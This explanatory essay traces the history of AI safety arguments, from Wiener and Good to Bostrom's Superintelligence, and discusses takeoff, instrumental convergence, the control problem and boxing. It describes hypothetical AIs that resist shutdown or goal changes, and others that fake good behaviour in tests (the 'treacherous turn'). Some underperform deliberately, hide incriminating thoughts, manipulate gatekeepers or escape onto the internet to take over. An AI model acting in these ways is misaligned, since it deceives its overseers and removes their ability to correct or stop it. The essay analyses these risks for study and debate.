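# How AI safety came to focus on aligning and controlling AGI, from Bostrom's Superintelligence onward

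## What was argued about machine superintelligence before 2014

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. That can include harm from a driverless car that misreads a road sign or a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon. But in the 2010s, many people who used the term meant the narrower problem of how to stop a future machine, more capable than any human, from pursuing goals its makers never intended. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known account of this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the book's ideas were older, some by half a century. They came from a few mathematicians, a science fiction writer and the members of an internet mailing list, and few came from people who built AI systems.

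Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Burden notes in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) that Bostrom worded his definition to fit any design. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered.

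Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. If future people could vastly outnumber the living, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction looks worth a great deal. This argument led many effective altruists to care about AI. But people worried about superintelligence before either movement had a name, so neither can explain where the worry came from.

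Much of the early argument leans on a model of choice from decision theory. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it weighs the utility of each outcome o by the probability that action a will produce it, and adds up the results:

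EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, comes to 5, so it beats a certain outcome worth 4. U can count anything, whether lives saved or paperclips. People often confuse utility with reward, which is a number that a training process gives a machine after it acts. In reinforcement learning, the machine adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Whether a real AGI would fit the model of a utility maximiser is an open question. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously fit it.

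### Warnings from 1951 to 1993

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen, except that the machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), came much closer to the later argument. Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that checkers programs of the day learned from records of past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. He therefore rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in.

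The danger Wiener described arises when people state a purpose badly and the machine runs too fast for them to notice in time. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may choose a plan that wins on points but destroys the country, if the scoring doesn't match what the country wants. Neither machine is generally cleverer than its owner. An off switch alone wouldn't be enough, because the operator also needs to know when to press it. Wiener concluded that if people can't step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

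He also worried about intelligence. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, and that complete cleverness and complete obedience do not go together. But he did not explain how a machine would become far more intelligent than its makers.

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

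Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and then set out a theory of how the brain works. He inferred an intelligence explosion from the premise that such a machine could design a better one. That premise leaves open how much better the next machine would be, and the explosion would die out if each further step got harder faster than the designers got smarter.

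Good returned to the proviso about docility. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, quotes Good in 1959 on the need to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", and in 1970 on why cutting the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one does with politicians. He wanted someone to start an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but they hadn't. The ideas kept appearing in scattered places, including novels. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a computer worm seeks resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

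Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence but thought Good had not followed it through, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

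He then considered the obvious remedies and found each inadequate. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, that person would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Building in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build one without them. Laws against the technology would only ensure that someone else built it first. He thought physical extinction was possible, and he wasn't sure it was the scariest outcome. He hoped people might still shape the starting conditions, and he favoured research that joined human minds more closely to computers.

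All of this is reasoning by analogy, as Vinge admitted. The astronomer Martin Rees placed him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden finds that scepticism reasonable because the claims had no formal framework or observations to support them.

### From a mailing list to institutes

People who took Vinge seriously met online on the Extropians mailing list, which had started in 1991. Many were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. The posts there by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include a debate among Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer still in his teens.

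In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the predecessor of today's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to build advanced AI itself rather than to monitor others' work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission from its tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In his announcement of its charitable status, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

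The institute later reversed its mission. It listed the old mission on its tax forms until 2006 and changed it in 2007, and in a joint paper Yudkowsky (2010) described the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Burden could not establish exactly when the institute changed its mind, but it may well have been before the forms changed, since tax wording probably lags behind what people think. The institute took its present name in 2013 according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, though Burden puts it in 2012.

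In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks and other large questions about humanity's prospects, including advanced AI. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at length. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Yudkowsky's posts became the initial material for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that opened in 2009 and became one of the main places where people argued about AI risk.

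### What the papers of 2001 to 2012 added

The Singularity Institute's first long statement was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By "Friendly AI" he meant systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people rather than harm them. He argued that designers could not rely on safeguards that depended on the machine staying unintelligent or believing something false, because these would fail once the machine outgrew them. Nor could designers assume that they would be able to restrain the machine by force.

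He explained the severity with the example of a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue is being conservative if she assumes half the expected traffic, but its engineer is being conservative if he plans for ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought Friendly AI called for the engineer's kind of caution. Designers should plan for a machine that becomes superintelligent in weeks or hours and controls its own molecular manufacturing, and they should assume that they would get no second try and could make no unrecoverable errors. On strict arithmetic, he noted, a 0.1% chance of this scenario should weigh as much as the certainty of one in which an AI ran a city's traffic, since the first puts billions of lives at stake and the second a few million. He didn't endorse the strict arithmetic, but he still held that the higher stakes justified more caution.

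The need for a safety margin is a good reason to prepare for a very fast takeoff, but it is not evidence that one is likely. Yudkowsky also thought a fast takeoff was likely, based on separate claims about the speed of transistors and the dynamics of self-improvement. A reader could accept his engineering advice and reject his forecast, but later literature tends to present the two together.

The most lasting part of the document may be its division of the work into three problems. Content meant getting the machine to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition meant getting it to learn what friendliness requires, and structure meant getting it to *want* to learn that. Yudkowsky thought that only structure was peculiar to Friendly AI, and that long lists of prohibitions missed the point. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so they needed a machine that would help correct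 those mistakes. He was fairly hopeful about this. He already knew the objection that an AI told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into computing hardware. He answered that an AI that understood what humans mean by "unfriendly" would recognize the problem. The document's policy chapter marks regulation with a minus sign. Burden reports that Yudkowsky later considered most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

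Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", brought the case to a new audience, the readers of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that also covered asteroids and pandemics. He warned at length against imagining an AI as a person. He also separated technical failure, in which a machine doesn't do what its designers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing, as with Wiener's bankrupt bottle maker. Yudkowsky opened a 2012 chapter, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

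In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, more plainly than Wiener or Yudkowsky had, that goal-seeking systems of almost any kind would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless designers took special precautions. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its moves, so it has a reason to acquire some and to improve its own program. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if someone rewrote the goal it would stop playing chess, which counts as a loss by the goal it has now. The argument doesn't require malice or a goal that is badly chosen in the ordinary sense. It does assume a utility-maximising agent, and it is weaker for a system that isn't much like one.

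In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), written for philosophers, Bostrom generalised Omohundro's drives under the name instrumental convergence. He also presented the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He specified that "intelligence" meant only something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Defining the term this way made his position much easier to criticise and therefore easier to take seriously.

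### What was missing by 2013

By then the argument had most of its parts but very little standing among computer scientists. Wiener had published in *Science*, but the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI* itself, after inviting comments on the draft from "the academic and futurist communities" in an announcement on the Extropians list. Omohundro spoke at a small conference on AGI, and Bostrom's paper appeared in a philosophy journal. None of the four texts appeared at a leading machine learning conference, where researchers in the field looked for work worth reading.

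Money was also short. Timelines Wiki lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, as two key funders for the years up to 2012. Ties with effective altruism grew stronger in 2013, but Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became a major funder, did not make AI safety a focus area until 2016.

There were almost no experiments before 2014, and Burden calls the work of that period "largely theoretical". The nearest thing to a test was a role-play about Vinge's locked house. Yudkowsky played an AI in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who had to refuse to let it out. In three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, the gatekeeper gave in. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could learn how Yudkowsky did it. Three games between acquaintances can't show much about superintelligence. At most, they give a reason to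 doubt people who are confident they could keep an AI in the box.

The people arguing about superintelligence had no machine of the relevant kind to experiment on. From 2012, neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, spread quickly through AI research and did well at recognising images. Yudkowsky had mentioned neural nets in 2001, in a table of assumptions for designers, among the assumptions he considered too optimistic to plan around. Machines that lack the skill to rewrite their own goals were in the same group. He told designers to prepare instead for a machine that understood its own goal system and could alter it at will.

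## The argument of Superintelligence, step by step

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, built his case over several chapters and hedged it heavily. Put briefly, it has five premises:

1. Intellects far beyond the human level are possible, and somebody will probably build one.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly human level, it may become superintelligent quickly.
3. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead big enough to let it take over the world.
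4. Its goals need not resemble ours.
5. Most goals would give it reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who got in its way.

If all five premises hold, one machine's goals will determine the future, and that future may not include people. Bostrom called this "a plausible default outcome", where "default" means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. His summary in chapter 8 covers only the last three premises. By then he had argued that superintelligence was possible and might come quickly, and he had used the speed to support the claim about a decisive lead.

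### Whether superintelligence is possible

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as software), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought that having several routes made it more likely that at least one would work. Most of the book is about artificial intelligence.

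A popular argument for that route is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. Bostrom thought this only put an upper limit on how hard the job could be, and that the limit might lie far above anything engineers can do. He estimated that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3.4 × 10^16. By his figures, another century of growth in computing power at the usual rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but he couldn't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

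A further problem is that we can infer little from our own existence about how easily intelligence arises. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10^30 of the planets that have simple life, anyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those planets.

Bostrom's comparison of brains with computers was better supported. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran through about two billion cycles. Signals in the brain travel at 120 metres per second or less, while signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. People can also copy and edit software. These comparisons suggest that intelligence could go well beyond the human level, but they don't show how to write a program that reaches that level, and Bostrom said that no blueprint for one existed.

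Bostrom cited expert surveys with median estimates of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought the experts had given too little weight to later dates.

### The takeoff and its formula

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People can test safeguards, train experts and negotiate treaties during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they can rely only on what they prepared beforehand.

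He summed up what determines the speed in a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. It can come from the project's own staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

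A couple of made-up cases show how much depends on recalcitrance. Write I for intelligence and t for time in years. Suppose that the system does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals I, and that recalcitrance stays at 10. Then:

dI/dt = I / 10 = 0.1 × I

The solution is I = I₀ × e^(0.1t), where I₀ is the starting level. This is ordinary compound growth, like money in a savings account, with intelligence doubling every ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.9 years.

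Now suppose that each improvement makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 10 / I. Then:

dI/dt = I / (10 / I) = 0.1 × I²

If I = 1 at the start, the solution is I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t). Intelligence reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 10 years. At year 10 the formula gives no finite answer. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

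Recalcitrance could also rise. If it grows as 10 × I, then dI/dt = 0.1, and successive doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. There is no intelligence explosion in this case, even though this machine, too, puts all its intelligence into improving itself.

Bostrom worked through a case much like the one in which capacity diverges. He assumed that outside effort alone had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months and that recalcitrance kept falling. In this scenario, the next doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 18 months. He offered this as an illustration and noted that physical limits would stop the growth.

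The formula assumes that intelligence and design effort can each be measured as a single number, on a scale where "twice as intelligent" means something. The examples above also make the two numbers equal, as though a machine twice as intelligent did exactly twice as much useful research. Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative" until somebody works out how to measure these things. Recalcitrance also can't be observed independently. It has to be calculated by dividing effort by progress, so the formula fits any history of progress, fast or slow, and can't be evidence that a takeoff will be fast. The important question is how recalcitrance behaves near the human level, and Bostrom conceded that nobody knew.

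He still had reasons to think it might be low there. One was what he called an overhang, an existing stock of something useful that a machine can use as soon as it is able to. When someone first writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run a great many copies. A machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at a computer's speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He also expected effort to increase, because a promising project attracts money and staff. Finally, he borrowed Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to people but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences.

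In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom had suggested that the transition might take "a matter of days rather than years". In the book he considered a slow takeoff possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. He admitted that a change of such size and speed had no precedent "outside myth and religion".

In *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of the chapter, one commenter called the case for faster takeoffs weak. The commenter argued that overhangs are one-off gains and that developers had probably used up both kinds already. If so, that case has to depend on a huge increase in effort.

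Burden summarises a broader objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, especially when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, examined past cases of sudden progress in depth and found that they were rare. Anyone who expects a jump in AI therefore needs a specific reason to think AI is different. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added that some people see computing power as the main driver of progress, and computing power grows fairly smoothly.

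Burden replies that continuous progress could still look very fast. In the diverging case, the curve has no jump before year 10, and a slightly worse machine always precedes a better one, as Christiano says, but it may do so by only a few weeks. Christiano's objection is strong against the idea of a machine going from useless to vastly superhuman overnight, but much weaker against a takeoff that lasts a year or two, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

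### From a lead to control of the world

Speed matters to the argument mainly because faster growth turns the same head start into a larger lead in ability. Suppose two projects are half a year apart. If both grow at a steady 0.1 × I a year, the leader stays about 5% ahead. If both follow the diverging curve, the leader is 50% ahead at year 9 and six times as capable as its rival shortly before year 10.

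Bostrom gave a similar example with a one-year takeoff. The leading project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, a level far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A rival that starts six months later is three months short of the crossover when the leader reaches strong superintelligence. He thought the leader could then disable its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

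Bostrom checked whether leads of that size were realistic by looking at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launches. The second country trailed the first by anywhere from about one month to five years. He concluded that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one together, and that a moderate takeoff could go either way. The premise about a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on the premise about takeoff speed.

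Whoever has a lead won't necessarily use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom raised this example and argued that the reasons for restraint might not apply to a machine. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, but an AI's goals might make that a fair bet. A single AI also wouldn't have to worry, as human conspirators do, that a partner will turn on it. The losses and uncertainty that discourage war are smaller for a side with far better technology.

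This argument assumes that the advanced system is a single agent with its own plans. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged that assumption in 2019 with a model called Comprehensive AI Services. As Burden describes it, Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task, such as designing circuits or checking contracts, with limited resources. Together they could outperform people at a wide range of work, but no single service would have the breadth or the motive to take over. Drexler thought such services would arrive before general agents and would be safer, and that people should prefer to build them.

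Ngo gave four arguments for expecting a general system first. One was that many complex tasks, such as running a company, are hard to split into parts that can be done independently. Burden adds that in deep learning a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one that people assemble from pieces, so companies will have a commercial reason to build general agents once they can. But Burden also grants Drexler the important point that if good services do come first, people could improve their chances by using them to help design safe agents.

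### Why its goals need not be ours

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He illustrated it with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point represents a possible mind. One of them might be a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system probably can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent and can rewrite itself won't stay intelligent for long.

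Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence let him set aside the common intuition that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. If a philosopher insists that the sand counter isn't fully *rational*, Bostrom can agree, because that doesn't make the machine any less capable.

But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and a superintelligence that loves people is possible too. To argue that a superintelligence may well have a strange goal, Bostrom needed a claim about how people build machines. He argued that a pointless goal is easier to program, and easier for a machine to learn, than a worthwhile one. It is simple to write a program that checks how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing. A programmer in a hurry to get the AI working would choose a simple goal. This claim is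 much more debatable than the orthogonality thesis, and it depends on the assumption that somebody picks a final goal and installs it.

Choosing a goal that sounds humane might not help. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies its goal as literally stated but violates its programmers' intentions. If a superintelligence is told to make us smile, it may paralyse our faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make us happy instead, it may put electrodes in our pleasure centres, or copy our minds into a computer and replay one blissful minute forever.

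His most famous example is an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into paperclips and then as much of the universe as it can reach. Bostrom listed this under another heading, "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns everything into equipment for pursuing its goal. He said the harm could come from the factories or from the surplus paperclips, and only the surplus counts as perverse instantiation.

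The obvious fix is to ask for a limited number of paperclips, and Bostrom considered several versions of this. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million, so it makes more to be safe. If the goal is exactly a million, it stops making them but keeps checking the count. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. Stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. If another count would raise its confidence to 99.99995%, counting has an expected utility of 0.9999995, so the machine counts again. It may also build ever larger computers to look for mistakes it has overlooked. The same problem arises if the goal is anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips.

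Bostrom also considered a machine that accepts the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success. That might work, but the first plan it generates could be to take over everything, which would easily meet the 95% threshold.

The arithmetic works only because the goal doesn't penalise extra effort. If the utility function subtracted even a small amount for each new computer, the machine would stop once another count was no longer worth the penalty. Bostrom acknowledged that a goal might penalise side effects in this way. He argued that it is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a solution than to find one, but he didn't claim that the problem had no solution.

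Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might know what we meant, as people often expect, and still not do it. Its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant, so it would care about their intentions only when that was useful, for example to stop them from shutting it down too soon.

According to Burden, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that working out what an operator wants is part of what we normally mean by intelligent behaviour. If a household robot flooded the kitchen because somebody asked for a clean floor, people would call it broken rather than brilliant but misaligned, and its makers would have to fix it before they could sell it. This makes people less likely to learn to build extremely capable machines without also learning to give them suitable goals. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who was talking about a finished machine that already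 has the wrong goal, but it makes people less likely to finish such a machine. Burden answers that alignment research is still proving harder than making systems more capable, and that a small error in a powerful enough system could be fatal.

### Why most goals would set it against us

Bostrom used instrumental convergence to explain why a machine that wanted to count sand would be dangerous even if it had nothing against people. He listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and acquiring resources. Omohundro had already described a chess robot with most of these drives. Bostrom added that a machine able to build self-copying probes could acquire a large part of the reachable universe by launching just one. People would then be a possible threat to the machine's goal,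 and their bodies would contain atoms it could use.

He qualified each item. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to good advice may not need to become smarter. Without technology that makes it easy, gathering more resources may not be worth the effort, and if an agent has equals, they may already have claimed everything. The danger is greatest when a machine has ambitious goals, advanced technology and no rivals, which is why the decisive strategic advantage matters so much to the argument.

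Burden reports Garfinkel's objection to this premise. Even if most possible designs have some property, the design that people choose may not have it. Garfinkel's example is an aeroplane with 100 windows, each of which can be open or closed in flight. There are 2^100 possible arrangements, or about 10^30, and only one has every window closed. An arrangement picked at random would almost certainly have an open window, but engineers don't pick at random, and they have strong reasons to keep every window closed.

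Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to seize resources, that may be very weak evidence about the machines companies will actually build. If progress is gradual, developers will see moderately capable systems take things they shouldn't, and they can change the next design. This seriously weakens any version of the argument that simply counts possible minds.

Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that pursue goals, and Burden notes that advanced AI won't necessarily do so. But Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that goal-directed systems will make more money, for example by trading shares, and will learn better because they can choose which data to learn from. If he is right, companies have a good reason to build the kind of machine that Bostrom worried about.

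The aeroplane comparison also has a weakness, because engineers can only remove faults they notice. An open window is easy to notice, but Bostrom thought a clever enough machine would hide its faults.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued that people cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe by watching it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. An unfriendly machine would cooperate during the test just as a friendly one would, because it would want to be released. It would drop the pretense only when it had become too strong for anyone to stop, a moment Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

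A short calculation shows why passing a test would then be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks that a machine is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that safe machines always pass the test. If unsafe machines pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this machine is safe to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. Now suppose that unsafe machines know what the testers hope to see and pass 99% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99), or 50.3%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. But the pass doesn't make the machine more suspicious either, and the treacherous turn gives no reason to think that a well-behaved machine is probably plotting.

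The 99% figure also assumes that the machine has goals that reach beyond the test, realises that people are testing it, works out that waiting will serve those goals, and fakes good behaviour convincingly. A machine that lacks any of these will fail the test, as intended. So some systems would probably be clever enough to try deception but too clumsy to get away with it, which would warn developers. Burden accepts that gradual progress would help people notice bad behaviour, but cautions that the ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if everything else improves slowly.

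Bostrom didn't expect a warning to be enough. An AI might fail the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. If programmers inspected its inner workings, it might learn to conceal incriminating thoughts. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way and let them shut it down, so that they would trust the next system and give it a similar goal.

Bostrom also described how sensible people could end up ignoring the danger. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people have good evidence that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Then a research group builds a far more intelligent machine, tests it carefully and gets excellent results. Greater intelligence did make AI safer while the machines were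 too weak to deceive anyone, but no one can tell from the data when that stops being true.

A treacherous turn can happen without any plan to deceive. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the best way to do that is to answer questions helpfully and earn money. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to realize that it could achieve its goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. It was never pretending, and an examiner who could read its goal perfectly would have found only a wish to make the sponsor happy.

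### What survives, and what readers remember

Burden concludes that none of these objections defeats the case for existential risk. The case doesn't require sudden progress, because people have since described catastrophes that unfold gradually, and the other disputed premises remain at least plausible. In one of Christiano's gradual scenarios, many AI systems run companies, factories and police forces, aiming at targets such as fewer reported crimes. They meet the targets without serving the purpose behind them, and competition keeps everyone using the systems. People slowly lose control, with no single moment when it becomes too late.

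This supports Bostrom's conclusion more than his argument. Christiano's scenario has no single machine with a decisive lead, and it relies on competition between people to explain why nobody stops. "At least plausible" is also a low standard for each premise in an argument with several. Five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, are all true only about a third of the time. Bostrom's premises aren't independent, so that figure doesn't apply directly to his argument, but it shows why accepting the premises one by one doesn't settle the conclusion. In 2023, Burden cited an evaluation of the whole case that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%.

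According to Burden, most people remember the book for a "brain-in-a-box" scenario, in which a single AI with its own goals becomes superintelligent very quickly, in a world much like today's, and takes over. Bostrom did describe such a scenario, in which the AI improves itself, hides its progress, escapes onto the internet and perhaps kills everyone with tiny machines it has secretly spread around the world. He also told readers not to fixate on the details, which he said nobody could know.

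The rest of the book discusses emulated brains and genetic selection as well as AI, and includes a chapter on worlds with many powerful systems, which covers wages, unemployment and population growth. Bostrom said he was not arguing that a breakthrough was near. He thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were more likely than the experts in his survey did. He warned in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong", but thought ignoring the subject would be a worse mistake.

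But the simpler version also has a basis in the book. Bostrom wrote in the same preface that we would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences. He also wrote that a takeoff, if it came, would "likely be explosive".

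## Bostrom's control problem and his list of remedies

If people couldn't repair a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, they would have to make it safe in advance. Bostrom called the question of how to do this the control problem. He derived it from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The legal scholar John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, gives the example of a buyer who pays an agent to find her a house. She can't check how many houses he looked at, and he mainly wants his fee and won't have to live in the house he picks.

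Bostrom saw two such problems in a project to build superintelligence. One is between the sponsors, perhaps a government or wealthy investors, and the developers they hire. The other is between the developers and the machine. He thought the sponsors' problem was difficult but ordinary. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and they deal with it by, for example, paying managers in shares and overseeing their work.

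Those remedies work because a manager wants money, fears dismissal and isn't vastly cleverer than the people who check the accounts. A superintelligence might differ in all three ways, and its good behaviour in tests would prove little because of the treacherous turn. Bostrom concluded that only the problem between the developers and the machine needed new methods.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the old methods of agency theory in economics and the common law of agency to the AI agents that companies now sell, which can browse the internet and carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Kolt considers both robust frameworks for many of the problems. The theory fits because an AI assistant uses its own discretion and knows things its user doesn't. The remedies fit less well, because a bonus or a lawsuit only influences an agent that cares about money or punishment. Kolt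 is also writing about assistants and virtual coworkers, while Bostrom was worried about a machine that could stop anyone from switching it off.

### Limiting what the machine can do

Bostrom divided the remedies into two groups of four methods each. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals.

The first kind of capability control is boxing, which restricts the machine's contact with the world. Developers can box it physically, by keeping it away from equipment and networks, or restrict the information that goes in and out, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers. According to IEET, Bostrom had few objections to physical boxes, except that they might have unnoticed weaknesses and might make developers overconfident. Boxes that restrict information depend on human gatekeepers, whom a clever machine might manipulate. All boxes make the machine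 less useful, and a perfectly isolated machine would be useless. Bostrom added that people couldn't study such a machine without ending its isolation, because whatever they observed could influence what they did next.

Incentive methods leave the machine freer to act but arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom compared this to a charitable foundation that has become more powerful than the billionaire who set it up. Even if the foundation stops pursuing her cause, it will obey the law to avoid fines and treat its staff decently so that they stay. But fines and laws can't restrain an agent strong enough to ignore them, so this method fails in any scenario where one machine gains a decisive lead. It has a drawback even when many machines keep one another in check, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will still use its share of power to make them,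 much as a foundation would waste its money if a random word generator had chosen its mission.

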